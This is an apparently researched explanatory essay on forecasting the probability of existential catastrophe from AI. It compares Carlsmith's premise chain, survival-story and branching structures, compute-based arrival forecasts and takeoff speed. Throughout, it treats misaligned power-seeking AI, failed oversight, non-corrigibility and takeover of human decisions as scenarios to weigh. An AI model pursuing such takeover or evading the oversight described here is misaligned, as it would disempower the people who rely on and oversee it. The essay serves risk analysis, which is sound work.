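Other forecasters with good records reached higher numbers after studying the same report. Samotsvety (2022), a forecasting group that includes a few superforecasters, discussed it section by section over several weeks. Almost all its members gave disempowerment by power-seeking AI at least a 5% chance by 2070, about ten times what the superforecasters' medians imply. In a later survey of 11 members, the combined estimate for misaligned takeover by 2100 was 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came before APS systems. Individual answers ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group has ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously.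 Among the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining the group, the combined estimate was 14%. Samotsvety did not publish answers to the separate premises, so readers cannot check whether its members also disagreed with the superforecasters on the fifth.

### The first premise in 2026

The first premise looks considerably more likely in October 2026 than it did in 2021. The July break-in at Hugging Face took planning and hacking ability. The AI Futures Project has also shortened its timelines this year. Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, used to put his median date for an AI that can take over an AI company's coding work at late 2029, and now puts it earlier.

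Evidence about strategic judgement is more disputed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems now probably forecast as well as superforecasters on the institute's test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024 and come from people who worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts. Even parity would not meet Carlsmith's standard, which requires a system to outperform the best humans. The weakness in long-range planning that the International AI Safety Report found also counts against current systems.

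The premise only requires that someone be able to build an APS system by 2070, which is 44 years away. A credence of 95% therefore seems a reasonable judgement, even though none of this proves that anyone can build one today. The next table changes the first premise to 95% and leaves the other answers unchanged.

| Whose answers to the other premises | Original product | Product with premise 1 at 95% |
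|---|---|---|
| Soares (three premises) | 77% | 86% |
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| Wallace (without premise 6) | 1.7% | 16% |
| Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Superforecasters' medians | 0.21% | 0.25% |

The change most affects people whose totals were low because they expected APS systems to arrive late. Wallace's product rises more than ninefold and overtakes Carlsmith's. The superforecasters' product barely changes, because they already expected APS systems and doubted the later steps. Even certainty about the first premise would raise Carlsmith's product only to 7.9%, so faster AI progress cannot by itself raise it above 10%.

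However, early arrival should also change the probabilities of other premises. When Carlsmith gave the third premise 40%, he noted that 50 years was a long time to make progress on alignment. Soares said he would be much more hopeful if AI of this kind came after 2070. If APS systems arrive around 2030 instead, researchers will have far less time. For illustration, if this raises the third premise from 40% to 55%, the product becomes 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.55 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.103, or about 10%.

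## Other structures and how the choice moves the answer

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eliezer Yudkowsky both distrust estimates that multiply a long series of probabilities. Splitting an event into many steps can make it look less likely than it is, a problem Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Other structures start from what humanity needs to survive, or mix the two approaches.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

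If a forecaster gives every step a probability of 80% no matter how many steps she uses, dividing the event into six steps instead of three roughly halves her estimate, from 0.8³ = 51% to 0.8⁶ = 26%.

The blogger jefftk's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of three errors behind this. One is that people avoid probabilities near 0 or 1. If each of the six steps deserves 95%, the product should be 74%, but a forecaster who cautiously gives each one 80% gets 26%. A motivated sceptic can lower the result further by listing more steps.

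People also fail to update on the earlier steps having happened when they estimate the later ones. Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's forecast that Donald Trump would have to survive six stages to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver judged the later stages, he pictured the weak candidate he then thought Trump was, rather than one who had already won several contests.

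Suppose, for illustration, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. Each of three steps towards disaster has a probability of 0.9 if it is hard and 0.3 if it is easy. Averaged over the two cases, each step has a probability of 0.6, so treating the steps as independent gives 0.6³ = 0.22 for all three. But once the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the probability of the second rises to 0.75. If the second also happens, the probability of the third rises to 0.84. The correct probability of all three is therefore 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84 = 0.38.

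Some of Carlsmith's reviewers may have made this error. Ten of them gave probabilities for both the third premise, that alignment is hard, and the fifth, that the damage grows into disempowerment. The five who thought the third premise most likely gave the fifth a median of 80%, while the other five gave it a median of 30%. They were all supposed to judge the fifth premise assuming the third was true, so doubts about the third should not have directly lowered their answers. But the gap could also arise without the error, because someone who expects people to be good at correcting faulty systems has a reason to doubt both premises.

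The third error is to leave out alternative routes to the same outcome. Carlsmith expected such routes to add little to his estimate, but they matter more if the event being estimated is any catastrophe that AI causes. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the probability of each category of catastrophe with and without a loss of control, and then the probability that humanity recovers. It concludes that an existential catastrophe is about as likely if people keep control of AI as if they lose it. If so, a chain that covers only takeover leaves out much of the total risk.

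### In defence of chains

The chain rule guarantees that multiplying correct conditional probabilities gives the correct answer however many there are, and some events do have many requirements. jefftk estimated the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope that someone will revive them later) works. Yudkowsky called the estimate "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". jefftk replied that he saw only one main route to revival and had made each probability conditional on the earlier ones. For example, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed.

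He admitted that it is hard to imagine several surprising steps coming true and to absorb what they would imply. His first version also had a fault of the kind Yudkowsky described, with so many categories of "other" problems that together they gave a 75% chance of failure for reasons he had not named.

His evidence that chains work comes from business. Companies estimate what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase, then multiply the shares. He says this works much better than guessing the final share directly, though he gives no figures. Companies can count how many customers complete each step, but nobody can do this for steps towards an AI catastrophe. The comparison therefore supports multiplying the steps more than it supports anyone's estimates for them.

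Someone who guesses a single number for AI takeover, such as 30%, without listing any steps may never have considered whether people would shut down dangerous systems after a first disaster. Listing the steps makes that omission easier to notice. To avoid choosing steps that produce a preferred answer, a forecaster can copy jefftk, who decided what probability would persuade him to sign up for cryonics before he built his model.

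### Starting from survival

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares objected to the structure of Carlsmith's estimate. Carlsmith treated disaster as the outcome that requires many things to happen, but Soares thinks survival is. He therefore sees the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough for disaster. If survival has six requirements, each with an 80% chance of being met given that the earlier ones are met, the probability of survival is 26% and the probability of disaster is 74%.

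This structure allows the same mistakes in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* discusses. People who are reluctant to assign 99% to any requirement will underestimate the chance of survival. An alarmed writer can lengthen the list of requirements for survival, just as a sceptic can lengthen the list of steps to extinction. Some of the listed requirements may also be unnecessary.

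Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, thought the target should be a lasting safe state. He drew a comparison to strategy board games, in which players aim for positions that make a win very likely instead of only trying not to lose. For AI, that might mean the major developers have slowed down, trustworthy systems monitor for dangerous ones, and researchers have time to work on alignment.

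Lifland argued that Carlsmith's premises lead readers to consider whether one particular system would disempower humanity, when they should consider whether anyone will ever deploy such a system. The difference can be large. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying a system that escapes human control, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Lifland's own answers to the premises gave 30%, and he predicted about 35–40% for existential catastrophe through AI by any route.

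Carlsmith replied that estimating the probability of a near-ideal future would be too broad a task, because it would require judgements about people misusing well-aligned AI, mediocre outcomes without any catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. But he accepted that it matters whether the world reaches a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity, and said his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes has to ask which states are stable enough to prevent them.

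Starting from survival and listing what it requires can also leave out success that nobody planned. Carlsmith gives some probability to alignment being easy, so that systems do what developers train them to do. Humanity could then survive even if companies were careless and treaties failed. A forecaster who lists international coordination as a requirement would wrongly count that future as a disaster.

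The deadline creates a similar problem, because people can be alive in 2050 without having reached lasting safety. Suppose there is a 40% chance of reaching lasting safety by then, and a 20% chance of extinction by 2050 if the world doesn't reach it. The probability of extinction by 2050 is 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, not the 60% chance of failing to reach lasting safety.

### AI Survival Stories

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) lists four routes by which humanity could survive. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so any one of them is enough for survival. Soares instead treats survival as requiring several conditions to all hold.

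| Route | How humanity survives | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful | AI keeps improving, and even human-level systems could be dangerous in large numbers |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | The whole world has to agree while each country and company gains by continuing |
| Alignment | The goals of powerful AI systems prevent them from destroying humanity | Their goals are likely to conflict with human goals |
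| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable systems that want to destroy humanity | Safety methods are fallible, and small risks accumulate over time |

The calculation multiplies the probability that technical barriers fail by the probability that a ban fails if they do, then by the probability that alignment fails if both have failed, and finally by the probability that oversight fails if all three have failed. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to being stranded on an island where either of two companies might send a boat. Calculating the chance of rescue requires knowing how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't.

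They calculate the result for several imaginary people. Each of the first four numbers in a row is the probability that one route succeeds if the earlier routes fail.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
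| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The alignment fan's result, for example, is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.216.

Two other figures in the paper need correcting. Cappelen and colleagues say that giving each route to survival a chance between 5% and 25% produces a risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower figure should be 32%, because 0.75⁴ = 0.316. They also say the strong optimist considers survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does, but 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's probability of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist's probability of survival is only 2.9 times the pessimist's (99.99% against 34.4%).

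The paper argues that the risk is at least 5%, since the difficulties with each route make the strong optimist's answers unreasonable. The moderate optimist's 6.25% is weak support for this, because it depends on the number of routes. Answering 50% for every route gives 25% with two routes and 3.1% with five. A better argument in the paper uses only two numbers. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of success, dangerous AI arrives in at least 20% of futures. Keeping the total risk below 5% then requires more than a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works.

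The paper considers the next few thousand years and also counts near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so none of these results is a probability of extinction by 2050. To estimate that probability, a forecaster would need new answers for all four routes, because a technical barrier would only have to last 24 years.

### What the lists leave out

Survival stories put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. As Vredenburgh (2025) notes in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, the reasoning starts from the assumption that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looks for ways out. Carlsmith's chain starts from survival, so a forecaster who forgets a route to disaster will make the probability of disaster too low, whereas one who uses survival stories and forgets a route to survival will make it too high.

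In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, Dung (2025) concludes that survival stories give an upper bound on the risk and chains of premises give a lower bound, so forecasters should use both. He thinks the survival stories neglect a route to survival in which there are many superhuman AI systems and the aligned ones restrain the others. If this route had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, it would lower the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 5%.

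Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point about the upper bound and are happy to add the fifth route, but they think they have missed little. They compare their method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. If the friend doesn't come, it will probably be for a reason on the list. The analogy is rather favourable to their method, because people know from experience why friends miss parties but have never seen a civilisation survive superhuman AI. Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that having many AI systems would make people safer. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, or the aligned ones might be weaker because alignment had made them less capable.

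Both bounds depend on the probabilities that people enter. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc argues that the paper gives no good reason to think alignment will fail, since a conflict of goals need not lead to destruction. Countries have conflicting goals and seek power without trying to wipe out humanity. Cappelen and colleagues reply that deterrence helps keep the peace between countries, but works only when the two sides have comparable power. If Svarc's argument persuaded the moderate optimist to raise the probability of alignment from 50% to 90%, the total would fall from 6.25% to 1.25%.

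### A branching formula

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use a tree with two branches that end in doom:

*P(doom) = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ + p₁ · p₂ · (1 − p₃) · p₄*

- *p₁* is the probability that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period. They define it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans.
- *p₂* is the probability that, once it arrives, it takes over the most important decisions and people can no longer interfere. This includes cases in which people hand over control willingly.
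- *p₃* is the probability that an AI that has taken over is misaligned from the start.
- *p₄* is the probability that an AI with good initial goals is not corrigible, meaning that it can't correct those goals when circumstances change or new side effects appear.

If all four are 0.5, the first branch gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the second gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. The total is 18.75%.

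The formula can also be written as *p₁ · p₂ · [1 − (1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]*. The first part, *p₁ · p₂*, is a chain like Carlsmith's. The bracketed part has Soares's structure, because after a takeover humanity needs the AI to be both aligned and corrigible. Considering only the initial goals would leave out a third of the risk in this example.

Very different beliefs can give similar totals. Growiec and Prettner get about 20% by assuming that transformative AI is certain and that the probabilities are 0.3 for takeover, 0.3 for initial misalignment and 0.5 for non-corrigibility. They get 15% if takeover has a probability of 0.8 but initial misalignment and non-corrigibility are only 0.1 each. They chose the inputs to match totals given by well-known people, including Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and warn readers not to attribute the inputs to those people.

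Growiec and Prettner's "doom" includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. If, for illustration, half of the doom cases end in extinction, the 18.75% probability of doom becomes a 9.4% probability of extinction. The formula also assumes that AI poses no existential risk without a takeover. They acknowledge that this leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, so the total risk would be higher.

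### One set of beliefs in four structures

A forecaster whose beliefs are consistent gets the same answer from every structure. For illustration, such a forecaster might divide 1,000 equally likely futures as follows. Technical barriers prevent dangerous AI in 300 of them, and a ban prevents it in another 100. Developers build it in the remaining 600. It is aligned and stays aligned in 360 of these, and in the other 240 it is misaligned from the start or becomes so later. People stop the misaligned AI in 160 of those 240 futures, and everyone dies in the other 80.

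For the branching formula, suppose AI takes over the important decisions in 300 of the 600 futures, consisting of the 80 that end in extinction and 220 in which it remains aligned. Suppose also that it was misaligned from the start in 50 of the 80 and became misaligned later in the other 30.

| Structure | Calculation | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of premises | 600/1,000 × 240/600 × 80/240 | 8% |
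| Survival stories | 700/1,000 × 600/700 × 240/600 × 80/240 | 8% |
| Branching formula | 0.6 × 0.5 × 50/300 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 250/300 × 30/250 | 8% |
| Subtracting all survivors | 1 − (300 + 100 + 360 + 160)/1,000 | 8% |

The structures give different answers when people fill them in inconsistently. Suppose someone holds these beliefs but cautiously moves every probability halfway towards 50%. The chain then gives 0.55 × 0.45 × 0.417 = 10%, the survival stories give 8%, and the branching formula gives 15%. Avoiding extreme answers lowers a chain's estimate when the correct probabilities are mostly above 50%, but can raise it when many of them are low.

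### Building two structures and reconciling them

It is therefore worth building two structures for the same event and deadline, one that lists what disaster requires and one that lists the ways humanity could survive. The forecaster should fill in the second without looking at her answers to the first, then compare the parts they have in common.

Suppose her chain gives 3%. In her survival stories, technical barriers have a 20% chance of success, a ban 10%, alignment 50% and oversight 60%. The probability that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 14.4%.

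| Shared question | Answer in the chain | Answer in the survival stories |
|---|---|---|
| Do developers build dangerous AI? | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Is it misaligned, if they build it? | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Do people fail to stop it, if it is misaligned? | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Extinction | 3% | 14.4% |

Her answers to the third question differ most, by a factor of two. She might realise that she was imagining a single rogue system when she filled in the chain, but every system over several decades when she considered oversight. The question covers every system over that period, so she moves most of the way towards 0.4. If she settles on 0.65, 0.4 and 0.35 for the three questions, her estimate becomes 9.1%. Averaging the two totals would have given almost the same figure, 8.7%, but she would not have discovered that she had been answering two different questions.

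## Estimating when dangerous systems arrive from compute requirements

Chains and survival stories both need a probability that somebody builds a dangerous system before the deadline. Carlsmith's 65% for 2070 drew partly on a model that starts from the human brain, and forecasters still use the method behind it. They put a probability distribution on the training compute such a system would require, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Then they project how much compute the largest training run will use in each future year. The probability of arrival by year *t* is the probability that the requirement is no higher than the compute available by then:

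*P(arrival by t) = P(requirement ≤ compute available by t)*

Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so forecasters project effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a base year. If algorithms have become three times as efficient, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP counts as 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Cotra's biological anchors

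Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, built the brain-based model in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) to estimate when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she based her compute estimates on the brain. These estimates vary widely depending on what counts as the brain's training. The medians below come from a summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and the weights are Cotra's.

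| Anchor | Assumption about training | Median FLOP, with 2020 algorithms | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Somewhat more computation than a brain does from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A roughly brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting up to about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | The network has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
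| Medium horizon | As for the short horizon, but with tasks lasting up to about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animal brains have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

For the evolution figure, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10⁴ operations a second. With 10²¹ such animals alive at a time for 10¹⁶ seconds, the total is 10⁴¹ operations.

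The lifetime anchor starts from the 10²⁴ operations a brain would do in 10⁹ seconds at 10¹⁵ operations a second. She raised this a thousandfold, partly because the language model GPT-3 had already needed about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text. She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and gave less weight to those between 10²³ and 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already. These adjustments removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability.

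The three horizon anchors differ in how long a model must work before anyone can tell whether a change improved it. If feedback takes a week instead of a second, each training example requires far more compute. Cotra was most uncertain about how long this feedback would take.

She then projected how much compute developers could afford. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of compute would halve about every 2.5 years and that algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's GDP. The model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

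### What has happened since 2020

Effective compute grew much faster than forecast. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7, according to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Their forecasts for spending and chip prices were close. Most of the error came from algorithms, which became about 3 times as efficient each year instead of 1.3 times.

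Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold in seven years. She rounded the rate down, and said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where researchers had more left to improve.

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP, so the medium-horizon median was 11.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) higher. Starting from 2020, growth of 3.6 times a year would close that gap in about 21 years, in 2041, while growth of 10.7 times a year would close it in about 11, in 2031. Cotra's median, 2052, was later still because she expected growth in spending and hardware to slow down.

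John Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version of the model and got 2030. Astral Codex Ten notes that this fits current opinion, but the match is weak confirmation because current opinion rests on much the same trends and nobody has yet built the system. The retrospective's criticism of how the original model handled uncertainty is more useful. Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out that she used single values for growth rates where she should have used distributions.

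### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the compute requirement has a median of 10²⁹ FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, so that it has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 10²⁷ and 10³¹ FLOP. The largest training run uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, and compute grows fivefold a year. By 2030 the largest run uses 5 × 10²⁶ × 5⁵ = 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP, or 10³⁰·². This is 1.2 orders of magnitude, or 0.6 standard deviations, above the median. If the logarithm of the requirement is normally distributed, there is a 72% chance that the largest run meets the requirement by 2030.

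The same distribution gives a 12.5% chance that the compute available in 2025 was already enough. If the system had not arrived by then, we exclude that possibility, as in Cotra's adjustment, and the probability for 2030 becomes (0.725 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 0.69.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | Probability of arrival | Given no arrival by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 12% | 0% |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 21% | 10% |
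| 2027 | 1.3 × 10²⁸ | 33% | 23% |
| 2028 | 6.3 × 10²⁸ | 46% | 38% |
| 2029 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | 60% | 54% |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 72% | 69% |

If 2026 also ends without such a system, the probability for 2030 falls to 65%.

The example so far assumes no algorithmic progress. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and reaches 3.8 × 10³² by 2030. The conditional probability rises from 69% to 96%.

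That result depends heavily on the median requirement, which is lower than most of Cotra's anchors imply. Five years of algorithmic progress at threefold a year would cut her medium-horizon median from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to about 10³² FLOP with 2025 algorithms. The next table compares results under the two medians, keeping the same standard deviation and assuming no arrival by 2025. In the last two rows, compute growth slows to a factor of 2.5 a year after 2027.

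| Growth assumption | Arrival by 2030, median 10²⁹ | Arrival by 2030, median 10³² |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 5×, no algorithmic progress | 69% | 18% |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 2× | 90% | 44% |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 96% | 61% |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 6× | 99% | 85% |
| Slower compute, no algorithmic progress | 49% | 8% |
| Slower compute, algorithms 3× | 90% | 43% |

### Growth rates and limits in 2026

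The fivefold growth rate is fairly well established. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. The largest training run it knows of is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same growth rate and calculates that, if it continued until 2030, developers could use about 3,000 times as much compute as now.

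Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. The safety report gives a range of 2x to 6x per year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites an estimate near the top of that range. Researchers usually measure this progress by looking for newer models that match an older model's performance with less compute, as in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), but few pairs of models allow a clean comparison.

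*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress at about 2.1 times a year, but attributes 88% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) to changes that save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If this is right, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the 90% and 43% in the last row of the table would be too high.

Growth in training compute may well slow. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of only 2.5 a year. Training runs can outgrow chip production only while developers train for longer or devote a larger share of the world's chips to their largest runs. Training runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, but runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and Epoch AI expects developers to reach that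 limit around 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

The leading developers don't yet use most of the world's AI compute, so they can still take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI argues that once they use most of it, growth in their compute will depend on total chip production. Production would be hard to speed up because the industry already invests nearly $1 trillion a year.

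Electricity and construction add delays. The largest data centres draw close to a gigawatt, enough for about a million American homes, and sites of that size take about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion should have the computing power of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, about 2.5 times that of the largest site known today. But developers can train across several sites, and they are still increasing their budgets. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI expects the main trends to last through 2030. A forecaster could reasonably give the slower path in the table a probability of a third or more, and would then average over both paths.

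### Dating arrival from what models can do

A forecaster can also extrapolate abilities directly. METR, which tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks and found that horizons had doubled roughly every three months since 2024, compared with every six or seven months over the whole period since 2019. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the spring, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, most of which were originally eight hours or shorter.

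Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings, which would happen around the start of 2027 at the faster rate or the start of 2028 at the slower one. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, which would happen between late 2027 and late 2029. But nobody knows which horizon would make a system dangerous. The AI Futures Project doubts that any finite horizon corresponds to its "automated coder" milestone, which is an AI that a leading AI company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose.

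In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone to mid-2028. By August the group preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the speed-up factor minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. The factor minus 1 would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to spring 2028.

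The starting value for the speed-up is disputed. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks selection effects biased the result downwards. Anthropic employees reported an average of 4 times. Starting from 1.2 would delay the date by about a year. Extrapolations from time horizons and company revenue gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

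### Why the dates differ by decades

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel survey, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) much later, in 2050, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Developers can afford the compute for transformative AI | No outside event halts research | 2052 |
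| Davidson's model with measured growth | AGI | Growth follows the measured and projected rates | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo's programming inputs, August 2026 | Automated coder | Progress as fast as technically feasible | 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

These forecasts concern different events, since an automated coder may not be able to do a lawyer's job. The institute's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives this century, which its experts gave a median probability of 80%. Without that assumption, their probability of AGI by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and their median date is later than 2050. Kokotajlo's forecast instead assumes that governments don't slow AI development.

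Definitions explain only part of the 22-year gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, a stricter standard than the institute's for non-physical work. One of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, thinks such an AI is quite unlikely to take more than five years to follow the automated coder once AI also speeds up hardware research. On that view, the group would expect the institute's kind of AI by about 2033. The other 17 years or so come from the no-slowdown condition and from disagreement about whether present trends will continue and how quickly success at programming will carry over to other work.

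Forecasts can depend a lot on what counts as transformative AI. In 2022, Cotra moved her median ten years earlier, to about 2040. One of her main reasons was that she had come to think AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, even if it could not do most other office work.

None of these milestones is the same as a dangerous system, so a forecaster estimating extinction risk should choose the ability her later steps require, such as Carlsmith's combination of strategic planning and hacking, and adjust the date accordingly. An automated coder might have that ability before AI could replace most professionals, or it might still lack the strategic judgement a takeover needs.

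### Is compute the limiting factor?

Yudkowsky rejected the biological anchors altogether. He saw no reason for an artificial mind to need as much computation as a brain, and he expected researchers to find a new approach that compute trends would not predict. Astral Codex Ten replies that no such approach has appeared and that progress since 2020 has come mainly from larger data centres. But Yudkowsky was right to expect AI earlier than Cotra did. He had argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first.

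The choice of anchors mattered less than critics expected. Removing all but the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's estimates, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Another critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the elaborate model depended on just one or two growth rates. He was thinking mainly of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, but he also warned about the estimate of algorithmic progress, which proved to be the serious error.

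A newer objection is that training compute no longer measures capability well. Since 2024, developers have also improved results by letting models reason longer before answering. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen 14 points a year since these reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that ability. The AI Futures Project, whose model uses effective compute, calls the idea of a single scale "increasingly fraught". Lifland, one of its forecasters, also suspects that a shortage of good training data would slightly delay the arrival of dangerous systems.

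Epoch AI defends the method by pointing out that many successful algorithms existed for decades before researchers had enough compute to make them work. This suggests that large amounts of compute are necessary, but not that they are sufficient. A forecaster can therefore multiply the method's estimate by the probability that enough compute would produce the system. If that probability is 0.8, for example, the 69% estimate for 2030 becomes 55%.

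Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, accepts most of the weaknesses that critics name. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defends using the method more modestly, to set limits on plausible dates. Training one enormous model is a brute-force approach, so a cleverer approach would bring the date forward. The method is therefore better suited to judging whether dangerous systems will arrive by 2050 than to choosing between 2029 and 2032.

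### What an early date does to the other factors

Even with a deadline of 2050, it matters whether a dangerous system arrives in 2029 or 2032, because the date affects how long people have to prepare. Suppose such a system causes extinction before the deadline with probability 15% if it arrives by 2030, and 8% if it arrives in the following decade. Two forecasters both consider arrival by 2040 practically certain, but the first gives 69% to arrival by 2030 and the second gives 18%.

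*First: 0.69 × 0.15 + 0.31 × 0.08 = 12.8%*

*Second: 0.18 × 0.15 + 0.82 × 0.08 = 9.3%*

A forecaster who used only the probability of arrival by 2050 would miss this difference, so she should divide the period into intervals and estimate the later factors separately for each. Early arrival does not necessarily make every factor worse, since a system built by 2030 would probably resemble the models that researchers can already study.

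## Estimating takeoff speed and what it changes

If a dangerous AI system arrives in 2030, takeoff speed can greatly affect what happens next. If AI takes ten years to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, legislators see several generations of systems go wrong before they face the strongest. If it takes three months, the strongest systems exist before most parliaments could pass a law.

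### What "fast takeoff" can mean

People use the phrase for several things that need not occur together. Carlsmith's report separates them and argues that AI could disempower humanity without any of them.

| Property | Meaning | How it could occur without the others |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | The rise in ability takes little time | The existing trend is already steep, and several companies follow it |
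| Discontinuous | The rise is much faster than past trends predicted | A rise that should have taken 30 years takes ten |
| Concentrated | One company, state or AI system ends up far ahead of the rest | One company slowly buys up most of the world's chips |
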